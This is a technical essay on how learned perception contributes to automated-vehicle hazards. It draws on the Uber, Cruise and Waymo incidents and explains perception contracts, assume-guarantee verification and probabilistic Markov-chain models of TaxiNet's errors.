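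Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the companies' reasons: the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them.

The NTSB did not identify which parts of the software were learned, but the classifier very probably was, at least in part. The discarding of positions, the goals for each class, the one-second delay and the braking limit look like hand-written rules, since the NTSB describes them as design features and some have fixed values.

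In the scheme of Smith and colleagues, the labels contributed with error, but whether they were expected is harder to decide. Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so by the definition the labels were unexpected. But people often cross roads this way, and the NTSB criticised Uber for poorly managing an anticipated risk from the system's limitations. An "unexpected" output may therefore reveal more about gaps in the developer's requirements than about the network.

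The NTSB's figures also allow a rough estimate of how changes to the software would have affected the outcome. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, even with Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted the crossing in time despite the wrong label. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph.

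After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the delay. Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that it classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The new software also included many other changes, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

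The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) also looks for the causes in the organisation. He warns about hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate what others could have foreseen. The stopping distances above are open to the same objection.

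### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by Cruise, ran over her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and released its analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same material to reconstruct the events independently.

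The legible passages identify one part of the driving software as learned, a deep-learning model that predicted how people and vehicles would move. The pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk and began to cross the taxi's lane about eight seconds before the taxi hit her. The model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the taxi arrived, and she did leave the lane in time. Because of this prediction, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in its lane. Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk.

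This is close to a real case of an accurate output contributing to a hazard. The prediction was correct, but it led the planning software to accelerate the taxi towards a crosswalk with a person on it. The taxi then had less time to react when something went wrong in the next lane.

At 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact, the learned model's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The rest of the system did not use this useful prediction, because the planning software only checked whether either would cross the taxi's own path.

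The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would just have avoided contact, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman emphasises that stopping was physically possible, and that the industry often cites superhuman reaction times as a reason to trust these cars. Both points seem fair, but Exponent and Koopman judge the taxi by different standards.

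The dragging is the clearer case. After the impact, the software used the pedestrian's last tracked position to determine which side of the taxi had been hit. The lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, could detect only her raised leg, and the track placed her beside the taxi, so the software recorded a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal one.

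The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and was already moving when a remote assistance team connected. When it finally stopped, the software still had not recognised that a person was underneath. The taxi stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

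The tracked position probably came from learned perception, though the relevant passages are blacked out. The collision detector compared sensor data with a threshold, and the choice between stopping and pulling over also looks like a hand-written rule. The map error was a fault in stored data.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman calls such problems functional insufficiencies, meaning the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. So the parts contributed to the hazard without failing in the usual sense.

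As in Tempe, the software's classification of the pedestrian was unstable, with correct labels appearing and disappearing in the last seconds before impact. According to the analysis released by Cruise, this had no effect on what the taxi did after the collision, because the software treated everything it hit, other than vehicles, as a possible person. In Tempe, a similar instability was part of the reason the car did not brake. This kind of error affected the two cars very differently because the rules surrounding the classification were different.

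### A school bus in Austin, 2026

In a more recent case, a human supplied the wrong information. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was letting children on or off. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the taxi had been the first vehicle to stop.

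These findings identify one fault in the loop fairly precisely. A human assistant gave the controller false feedback, and the controller acted on it. The assistant's answer seems to have taken precedence over whatever the taxi's own perception had concluded about the bus.

Other incidents suggest that the software was also at fault. In December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off too early, and that it had already updated the software (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations after the November update. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The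 NTSB's preliminary findings do not determine a cause, so blaming either the assistant or a learned component for the whole pattern would be premature.

### Can one part be responsible?

Exponent considered it impossible to assign a single root cause to the San Francisco crash as a whole, but it did name one for the dragging. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side impact. Exponent listed the map error as a contributing factor. This ranking is hard to justify, because correcting either error would probably have prevented the dragging. If the software had classified the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been right, the taxi would already have been in an acceptable place and would not have needed to move.

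Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before it moved again, a rule that would also have prevented the dragging. Any of three separate changes could therefore have prevented it. If we measure each part's share of the hazard by the harm that correcting it would have prevented, every part gets the full share, and the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. A statement such as "perception caused 40 per cent of the hazard" has no clear meaning in such a case.

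Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, which examines one component at a time. They write that a component's contribution often depends on other components and on how they interact. Examining components separately is still useful because different teams build them and each team needs to know what to fix. But the analyst should also record the conditions under which a component contributes to a hazard. For Uber's classifier, the entry would be that a changing label can lead to a collision if the path predictor discards earlier positions when the label changes. The path predictor's team would then know that its rule matters too.

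### When there is no reference value

A more basic objection is that "accurate" and "expected" both require a reference to compare the output with, and there may be no suitable one. Smith and colleagues accept that some settings have no ground truth. Even where references exist, the choice between them can determine which mode applies. In the example of the old lane markings, the network's estimate is accurate when compared with the distance to the old paint but has a large error when compared with the distance to the edge of the current lane.

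The drone's left turn has the same problem. It counts as accurate because it earns the highest reward, but the developers chose a reward that did not account for the rules of the air. If it had, the same turn would be an error. When a model makes a prediction, the true value does not exist yet. The term "expected" is no more definite, as the Tempe crash showed, because more outputs count as unexpected when a developer writes less detailed requirements.

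The best reply is that the safety threshold does not depend on any of these references. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can define it in terms of the state of the whole system, such as the car's distance from the lane edge or the separation between two aircraft. Engineers can measure these quantities in a simulator or on a test track without knowing what the network should have output. They can therefore establish that an output contributed to a hazard even if they disagree about whether it was accurate. The mode then serves only to guide the remedy, and analysts who disagree about it can at least record which reference each used.

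This reply works for the idea of contribution but is weaker for the four modes, which remain partly a matter of convention. Smith and colleagues also do not explain how to convert a limit on the car's position into a limit on the network's output. Without that conversion, the position limit is of little use to the people training the network.

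## Deriving a requirement for learned perception from vehicle safety

Engineers can convert a limit on the vehicle's position into a limit on the perception network's output by working backwards from the vehicle's motion. The resulting limit is how wrong the network may be, in each state of the vehicle, before the vehicle becomes unsafe. This is more useful for safety than the usual measure, the network's average error on test pictures. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) derives such limits from the safety requirement of the whole vehicle. Engineers can write down that requirement even though they cannot specify the network itself.

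### The loop as an equation

The method needs the control loop in mathematical form. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it as

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *g*(*h*(*x*, *e*)))

which is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is the true state of the vehicle, for example the taxiing aircraft's sideways offset and heading, and *e* is the environment, such as the light, the weather and the condition of the paint.
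- *h* is perception, meaning the camera and the network together. It turns the state and the environment into an estimate.
- *g* is the controller, which turns the estimate into a command.
- *f* is the plant, the control engineer's word for the controlled process. It turns the present state and the command into the next state, *x*′.

The next picture depends on *x*′, which closes the loop. Engineers know *g* because they wrote it, and they know *f* fairly well from physics. They can run *h* on as many pictures as they like, but they have no usable formula for it, and they cannot list everything that belongs in *e*. If the controller has a memory, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller, *x* has to include that too.

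An invariant set is a set of states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. If every state in the set is safe and the vehicle starts in one of them, it stays safe. Engineers therefore only have to check that a single step from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. They can find such sets in several ways, including with the barrier constraints that some run-time guards use. An invariant set of safe states is often smaller than the full set of safe states. For example, an aircraft rolling fast towards the edge of a taxiway is safe while it is still on the pavement, but if no steering command can keep it there, its state cannot belong to an invariant set of safe states.

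### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract gives, for each true state *x*, a set *M*(*x*) of outputs that perception may produce in that state. In the definition that Miao and colleagues use, it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state in the invariant set, and in every environment under consideration, the actual output *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*).
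- Correctness: from every state in the invariant set, any output in *M*(*x*) leads to a next state that is also in the invariant set.

If both conditions hold, a vehicle that starts in the invariant set stays there. At each step, conformance keeps the network's output inside the contract, and correctness then keeps the next state inside the invariant set. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Every network conforms to a contract that allows all outputs, but the controller cannot keep the vehicle in the invariant set under all outputs. A contract that allows only the exact true value is correct if the controller works with perfect perception, but no real network conforms to it.

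Having two conditions lets engineers check them separately. Correctness involves only the plant and the controller, so engineers can prove it without using any images. For example, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) considers the worst sequence of perception errors and disturbances that a vehicle could meet over a fixed period. Conformance involves only the camera, the network and the environment.

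Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that one part of a system is safe under an assumption about the rest, then show separately that the rest satisfies the assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this to the taxiing aircraft. The method first checks the controller and the plant with perfect perception, to find any faults unrelated to the network. An algorithm then works backwards from the aircraft leaving the taxiway to compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that still ensures safety. It is the weakest because every network that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway satisfies it.

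Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that the real network satisfies the assumption. They call a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and the camera and its surroundings are too hard to model mathematically.

### An example with an 8-metre limit

Suppose a vehicle has to stay within 8 metres of a centre line, and *x* is its offset in metres, positive to the right. At each step the controller moves the vehicle back by half the offset that the network reports, and a disturbance such as wind pushes it by up to 1 metre either way. If the network reports *y* and the disturbance is *d*, then

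*x*′ = *x* − *y*/2 + *d*

The invariant set is every offset from −8 to 8 metres. The disturbance can shift the offset by up to 1 metre in either direction, so *x* − *y*/2 must lie between −7 and 7 to keep the next offset in the set. The report *y* must therefore lie between 2*x* − 14 and 2*x* + 14, and this range is the contract *M*(*x*).

| True offset | Acceptable reports | Tolerable error to the left | Tolerable error to the right |
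|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −14 to 14 m | 14 m | 14 m |
| 4 m | −6 to 22 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| 8 m | 2 to 30 m | 6 m | 22 m |

At the centre, an error of up to 14 metres in either direction is tolerable. At 8 metres right of the centre, the vehicle is at its limit, and an underestimate is tolerable only up to 6 metres. If the network reports 1 metre there, the controller moves the vehicle back by only half a metre, and the wind can push it out to 8.5 metres. An overestimate of up to 22 metres is tolerable at the same position, because the controller then moves the vehicle 15 metres left, to −7 metres, and the worst wind pushes it to −8 metres.

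A single accuracy figure cannot express this requirement. The largest error tolerable in both directions at every offset is 6 metres, but a 6-metre limit would reject some safe networks. For example, a network that always reports twice the true offset is wrong by 8 metres at the edge, but the controller then brings the vehicle exactly back to the centre at every step, and the wind moves it away by at most 1 metre. Another network might be exact everywhere except at the edge, where it reports 7 metres too little. Its average error would probably be far smaller, yet it could let the vehicle leave the permitted area.

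In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the disadvantage of using a single figure for perception error. They started from the errors a network makes rather than the errors a vehicle can tolerate. They simulated an underpowered car that has to gain momentum on one hill to climb another, with a network that estimates its position from blurred images. From bounds on the network's error, they computed the range of positions the car might occupy at each moment, with 95 per cent confidence.

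With one error bound for all states, this range was 0.939 at its widest, nearly the whole distance from the start to the goal, so it gives almost no information about where the car is. With separate bounds for seven regions, whose boundaries an optimisation algorithm chose, the widest range was 0.115, but the computation took about five times as long.

### Choosing the invariant set and fitting the contract

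The contract also depends on which invariant set the engineers choose. With perfect reports, the vehicle in the example would never leave the range from −2 to 2 once it was inside, since half of 2, plus 1, is 2. If the engineers chose this tighter range as the invariant set, the contract would allow no underestimate at 2 metres. Hardly any real network could meet that contract, although the vehicle would still have 6 metres to spare.

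Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, had this problem with a simulated lane-keeping car. Their strict invariant required that a measure combining the car's distance from the lane centre with its heading error never increase. Close to the centre, an estimate with even a tiny error can place the car on the wrong side of the line, so good estimates broke the invariant. They divided the car's possible offsets and headings into 40 regions. In 22 of these, the network's estimates preserved the invariant on every training image. When they relaxed the invariant near the centre, the number rose to 30 with the same network and images.

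A learning algorithm found the contracts by proposing a rule that covered the acceptable estimates on the training pictures. A solver then searched for an estimate that the rule allowed but that would break the invariant, and the algorithm revised the rule until the solver found no more. With the relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3 metres per second, this produced a contract for each of the 40 regions. In the ten regions where the network sometimes made dangerous errors, the contract covered only the network's acceptable estimates. In some of these regions, the car is far from the centre and pointing away from it, so the developers also learned where the network needed improvement.

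Checking estimates against a contract can reveal errors that have no visible effect in a successful test drive. In one picture, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, so the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. This mistake did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speed. Since the contract has to hold for the whole range of speeds, the estimate violates it even when the car is going slowly.

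### Correcting estimates during operation

In operation, the vehicle has no access to its true state, so its software cannot look up *M*(*x*). Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. For each report *y*, the inverted contract lists every true state in which *y* would be an allowed output. In the 8-metre example, a report of 2 metres is possible at any true offset from −6 to 8. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used a related idea, in which a learned function gives the likely error for each perceived value so that the controller can allow for it.

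The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of the listed states. For example, if the camera indicates a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, but the true gap could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as it would for a gap of 22 metres.

Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated cruise-control system that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One network detected the car ahead and another found the lane markings. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when the controllers used the true values instead of the networks' estimates. When they used the estimates, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it collided or left its lane.

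The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 scenarios, and the nine safe ones stayed safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe simply by crawling or stopping.

In the logs of the 12 scenarios that the correction did not recover, the true state was missing from the list of possible states, so the controller was preparing for the worst case among the wrong states. This could happen because Miao and colleagues trained a further network to produce the list instead of calculating the inverse of a proven contract. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. On held-out data, the list contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Their proof of safety requires 100 per cent, so it does not guarantee the 33 recoveries, which are an experimental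 result.

Missing states probably don't explain all the failures, because the number of failures varied widely between controllers. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three drove on the same roads in the same weather with the same networks. The third controller may have kept the car in states where the list was reliable, or coped better when the list was wrong. Miao and colleagues do not investigate which.

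The riskiest-state rule also requires that a command that is safe in the riskiest state be safe in all the less risky ones. This is reasonable for the gap to the car ahead, since braking for a short gap also prevents a collision when the gap is longer. It fails for lane position if the list includes states on both sides of the lane.

In the 8-metre example, the riskiest state for a report of 2 metres is 8 metres to the right, so the controller would move the vehicle 4 metres to the left. If the vehicle were really 6 metres to the left of the line, it would end up 10 metres to the left. Without the correction, the controller would have moved it only 1 metre, which is safe from every offset on the list. Miao and colleagues include closeness to the lane edge in their risk measure, so their method seems sound only when the list is narrow enough to avoid this conflict.

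### Combining proofs and tests in ScenicProver

Assume-guarantee reasoning can also cover the rest of the system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which engineers write a contract for each component and support it with a mathematical proof, simulation tests or an explicit assumption. The tool combines these into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement. It also prints the argument, with every proof, test and assumption it depends on, in a form that could go into a safety case.

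Vin and colleagues' main example is an automatic emergency brake. A radar, a laser and a camera each measure the distance to the car ahead, and the software uses the median of the three readings. The researchers assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. The camera, which represents a learned component, has no guarantee.

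When the conditions for the radar and the laser both hold, two of the three readings are accurate. The median is then either one of those two or a value between them, so it is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Vin and colleagues proved this with the proof checker Lean. The proof covered 35 per cent of the simulated cases, so they could spend all their testing time on the rest.

After eight hours of simulation, the combined method gave a lower bound of 94.59 per cent on the share of cases in which the car keeps its distance. Testing the whole system for the same time gave a bound of 91.55 per cent, which the combined method had passed within 15 minutes. Both bounds have 99.8 per cent confidence. In a second example, a drone flew along a wall in the wind. The proof covered 53 per cent of cases, and the bound rose from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent.

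When the system needs both of two contracts to hold, the tool adds their probabilities of failure, which is the cautious choice, and multiplies their confidence levels. In the braking example, multiplying 99.9 per cent for the perception tests by 99.9 per cent for the assumed braking performance gives the overall confidence of 99.8 per cent. Multiplying confidence levels is valid only if the two sets of evidence are independent, which Vin and colleagues assume. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

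The examples show that the method saves testing time, but they reveal little about learned perception. The "camera" in the braking example adds a small random error to the true distance and contains no network. Such an error is much easier to handle than the lasting errors that a shadow can cause in TaxiNet. The proof also depends on the camera's reading not mattering in the cases it covers. Engineers would have no such cases to set aside for a vehicle whose only position sensor is learned.

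### Can engineers rely on the premises?

The weakest premise is conformance, because engineers can only test it on samples. Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove it, but *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the sampling a statistical basis for an aircraft that lands by camera. It uses −ln δ / (2ε²) samples to estimate the share of conforming outputs to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong. A margin of one percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence require about 34,500 images.

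This is practical, but the result is weaker than the contract requires. If the samples show that 99 per cent of outputs conform, then at ten pictures a second an output would violate the contract every ten seconds on average, and several violations may occur in a row. Strictly, the figure should also be measured on pictures that were not used to fit the contract, but Li, Ji and colleagues use the same data for both.

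One reply is to model the camera mathematically and calculate which images are possible in each state. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, do this for geometric changes in the image and obtain guaranteed bounds in benchmark control problems. It is less clear how the approach would handle worn paint or glare. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned substitute for perception, but someone must then show that the substitute behaves like the real camera and network. Other researchers work with the probability of each error instead of fixed bounds, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025).

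Choosing the environments is also difficult. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the factors that matter most, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may not know all of them. For the landing aircraft, Li, Ji and colleagues varied the brightness and the angle of the sun in a simulator, and the brightness and the amount of snow in pictures of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. Their algorithm starts with the full range of conditions and shrinks it until the contract is correct. The remaining range gives engineers a reasoned operating domain for the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Refining Perception Contracts* and found that a low sun could make a vision-based system unsafe.

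But the algorithm can only exclude conditions that someone has thought of varying. If the experts had listed only fog and rain for TaxiNet, they would have missed the aircraft's own shadow. Many researchers do not state such assumptions. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer formal guarantees for computer-controlled machines. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, only 8.5 per cent of the labels were for sensing and perception.

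A contract also applies only to the controller it was derived for. If engineers retune the controller in the 8-metre example to remove the whole reported offset at each step instead of half, the true offset cancels out and the tolerable error becomes 7 metres in either direction everywhere. At the edge, the vehicle can now tolerate a slightly larger underestimate than before. At the centre, where an error of 14 metres used to be tolerable, an error of 10 metres now takes the vehicle out of the permitted area. A network that met the old contract may therefore violate the new one, even though the network itself has not changed.

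Test data can become invalid in the same way, because a different controller takes the vehicle through different states and so produces different pictures. Waite and colleagues computed bounds that hold only for data gathered with the controller that will be in use, and they leave other cases to future work. A team that changes the steering software therefore has to prove correctness again and probably has to collect new pictures.

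## Replacing learned perception with a probability model

A perception contract guarantees safety only while the network's outputs satisfy it. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the weakest assumption under which the taxiing aircraft stays on the taxiway, but a real network will sometimes violate that assumption, and the proof does not estimate the danger when this happens. To estimate it, engineers need to know how often the network makes each kind of error and what the aircraft does as a result.

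*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the neural network with a table of probabilities. For each true state of the aircraft, the table gives the probability of each estimate the network might produce. The model keeps the steering rule and the aircraft's motion unchanged, so a computer can calculate the chance that the aircraft ever becomes unsafe. The size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network. To fill it in, engineers only have to run the network on pictures for which they know the true state.

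### The network's measured errors

Boeing supplied 11,108 such pictures for TaxiNet. The network's average error on them was about 1.2 metres for the sideways offset and 7.9 degrees for the heading. A table needs a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided offsets of up to 8 metres either side of the line into five states, each 3.2 metres wide, and headings of up to 35 degrees either way into three, each about 23 degrees wide. Heading state 0 covers headings within about 12 degrees of straight ahead, state 1 covers more negative headings, and state 2 covers more positive ones.

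Counting how often the network read each true state as each possible state gives a confusion matrix, which developers of classifiers routinely produce anyway. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (roughly straight) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| 1 (negative side) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
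| 2 (positive side) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The model's probabilities are the percentages, each calculated by dividing a count by the total for its row. The network was right for 70 per cent of the pictures. Of its 3,333 errors, 93 per cent were towards the negative side, so it has a strong bias. This bias does not cancel out as scatter would, and the average error of 7.9 degrees does not show it.

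The wide states also distort the count. If the aircraft's angle is +11 degrees and the network reports +13, the table records an error, although the estimate is off by only 2 degrees. An estimate of +11 degrees when the true angle is -11 is off by 22 degrees, but the table records it as correct.

### From the table to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, which depend only on the current state. Each step of the taxiing chain is one pass through the control loop, with a random estimate from the table replacing the network's output. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead to that move.

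With five offsets and three headings, the aircraft has 15 normal states. Boeing also provided two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from it, because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the probability that the chain ever violates each property. The network's outputs can never indicate a violation because they are scaled to stay within the permitted range, so even an aircraft that had left the taxiway would be estimated to be on the pavement.

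A smaller chain with only the heading shows how the calculation works. Suppose each turn changes the aircraft's heading by one state. The controller steers straight when the network outputs 0, towards the positive side when it outputs 1, and towards the negative side when it outputs 2.

An aircraft in state 2 then has a 51.6 per cent probability of returning to state 0. It has a 37.7 per cent probability of staying in state 2, because the network classifies it as pointing straight. There is a 10.7 per cent probability that the network outputs the opposite side and the controller turns the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. An aircraft in state 0 has a 30.4 per cent probability of moving to state 2, because the network so often outputs state 1 when the aircraft is pointing straight.

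An aircraft that starts in state 0 cannot violate the limit in the first step. Its chance of doing so in the second is 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3 per cent. Repeating the calculation for ten steps gives a total chance of about 28 per cent.

Engineers can now change one entry in the table to see how sensitive the hazard is to that kind of error. If they retrain the network so that it never reads state 2 as state 0, its most common mistake in that state, the ten-step risk falls only from 28 to 21 per cent. If they instead stop it from reading state 2 as state 1, which happens less than a third as often, the risk falls to zero. Reading state 2 as 0 leaves the aircraft's heading unchanged, so the controller gets another chance to correct it, but reading it as 1 makes the controller turn the wrong way. A developer who only wanted to raise the network's accuracy would probably fix the more common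 mistake first.

### How reliable the probabilities are

The risk in that example falls to exactly zero because the network never read state 1 as state 2 in 2,101 pictures, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. If the pictures are independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

For this reason Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the probabilities and carry them through the chain to get a range for the risk of the whole aircraft. The intervals for common errors are fairly narrow. For example, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval from 35.6 to 39.9 per cent for reading state 2 as state 0.

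The intervals account only for the limited number of pictures. To compute them, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent samples of what the aircraft will see in operation and that conditions do not change afterwards. They describe relaxing these assumptions as a challenge for future research.

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss rare pictures. If one picture in 10,000 shows something unusual, such as a strange pattern of reflections, there is about a one in three chance that none of the 11,108 pictures shows it. An aircraft that takes ten pictures a second would meet such a picture every 17 minutes on average. If the network always misread it, the error might never appear in the table. If the error did appear, it would barely change the percentages in a table this size, even if it were the most dangerous error.

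### Rejecting doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects pictures the network is likely to misread. The check uses rules, extracted from the network, that describe which internal values tend to accompany wrong outputs. Unlike the table, it requires access to the network's internals. When a picture fails the check, the aircraft takes another one. After a set number of failures in a row, it aborts or switches to a safe mode.

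Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues then built new tables from only those pictures, since the controller would never act on the others. They report that the check makes the whole system safer.

However, the aircraft will also abort more often. Suppose it can take up to three pictures in each step and aborts if all three fail the check. If each picture fails independently with a probability of 17.9 per cent, all three fail in about 0.6 per cent of steps, so the aircraft would abort in roughly a fifth of all 40-step runs. But pictures taken from the same place moments apart look almost the same, so a second picture will often fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case where all three pictures always pass or fail together, the aircraft aborts in 17.9 per cent of steps and taking more pictures does not help.

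The model also uses the same pass rate for every state of the aircraft, although Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that separate rates would be more precise. The single rate matters if the check mostly rejects pictures taken when the aircraft is far off course, because the aircraft would then lose its position estimates just when it most needs to correct its path.

### Errors with a common cause

The same problem arises with the misreadings, because the chain draws each estimate from the table independently of the previous one. Suppose the aircraft stays in heading state 2 for three pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance that the network reads all three as state 0 is 0.377 cubed, or about 5 per cent. If one lighting condition causes all these errors and lasts for all three pictures, the chance is 37.7 per cent.

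Both possibilities could produce the same table, however many pictures it includes. To tell them apart, engineers need to know which pictures were taken under the same conditions, or test the network on continuous sequences.

Assuming that errors are independent can make the model too pessimistic if a single misreading is enough for an accident. Over ten pictures, an error with a rate of 10.7 per cent occurs at least once with a probability of 68 per cent if the errors are independent, but only 10.7 per cent if one lasting condition causes them all. The assumption mainly understates the danger when the controller can recover from one misreading but not from several in a row, which is the usual situation for a vehicle that corrects its course many times a second.

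Light is clearly a shared cause of TaxiNet's errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones.

The difference is even greater for the misreading in the example above. Watson and colleagues published part of the confusion matrix for each kind of light. Among the published estimates for an aircraft near the centre line in heading state 2, the network classified the aircraft as pointing straight in 3 of 262 bright pictures and 188 of 295 dark ones. With a single table for both kinds of light, the calculated chance of three such misreadings in a row is about 4 per cent. It rises to about 14 per cent if the light stays the same for all three pictures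 and the errors are otherwise independent.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

Watson and colleagues therefore made a separate table for each kind of light. Their tables also treat offset and heading together, whereas the 2023 model treated errors in the two as independent. The researchers divide a journey into scenarios, each 20 steps long and in one kind of light. For every starting state, they compute the probability that the aircraft fails during the scenario and, if it does not fail, where it is likely to be at the end. Engineers can then combine scenarios in any order without repeating the whole calculation.

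These are the probabilities that the aircraft exceeds one of the two limits within 40 steps:

| Light in steps 1–20, then 21–40 | Starting on the line and pointing straight | Starting at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for both | 30.7% | 39.9% |

Each figure is a worst case that allows up to a 10 per cent chance of starting in some other state. Watson and colleagues warn that the model is coarse and that readers should not take the absolute values too literally. The comparison between the rows is more informative. Using one table for all pictures, as in the 2023 analysis, gives a risk of 30.7 per cent, which does not show that the aircraft is about 18 times more likely to fail in the dark than in bright light.

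The figure of 30.7 per cent is not far off the average risk. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the pictures were bright. If 43 per cent of journeys took place entirely in bright light and the rest entirely in the dark, the average risk would be about 33 per cent. But an average does not show the risk in a particular light, so the separate tables are much more useful for deciding whether the aircraft may taxi at dusk. They give engineers a reason to restrict the operating domain to bright conditions, or to collect more dark pictures for training.

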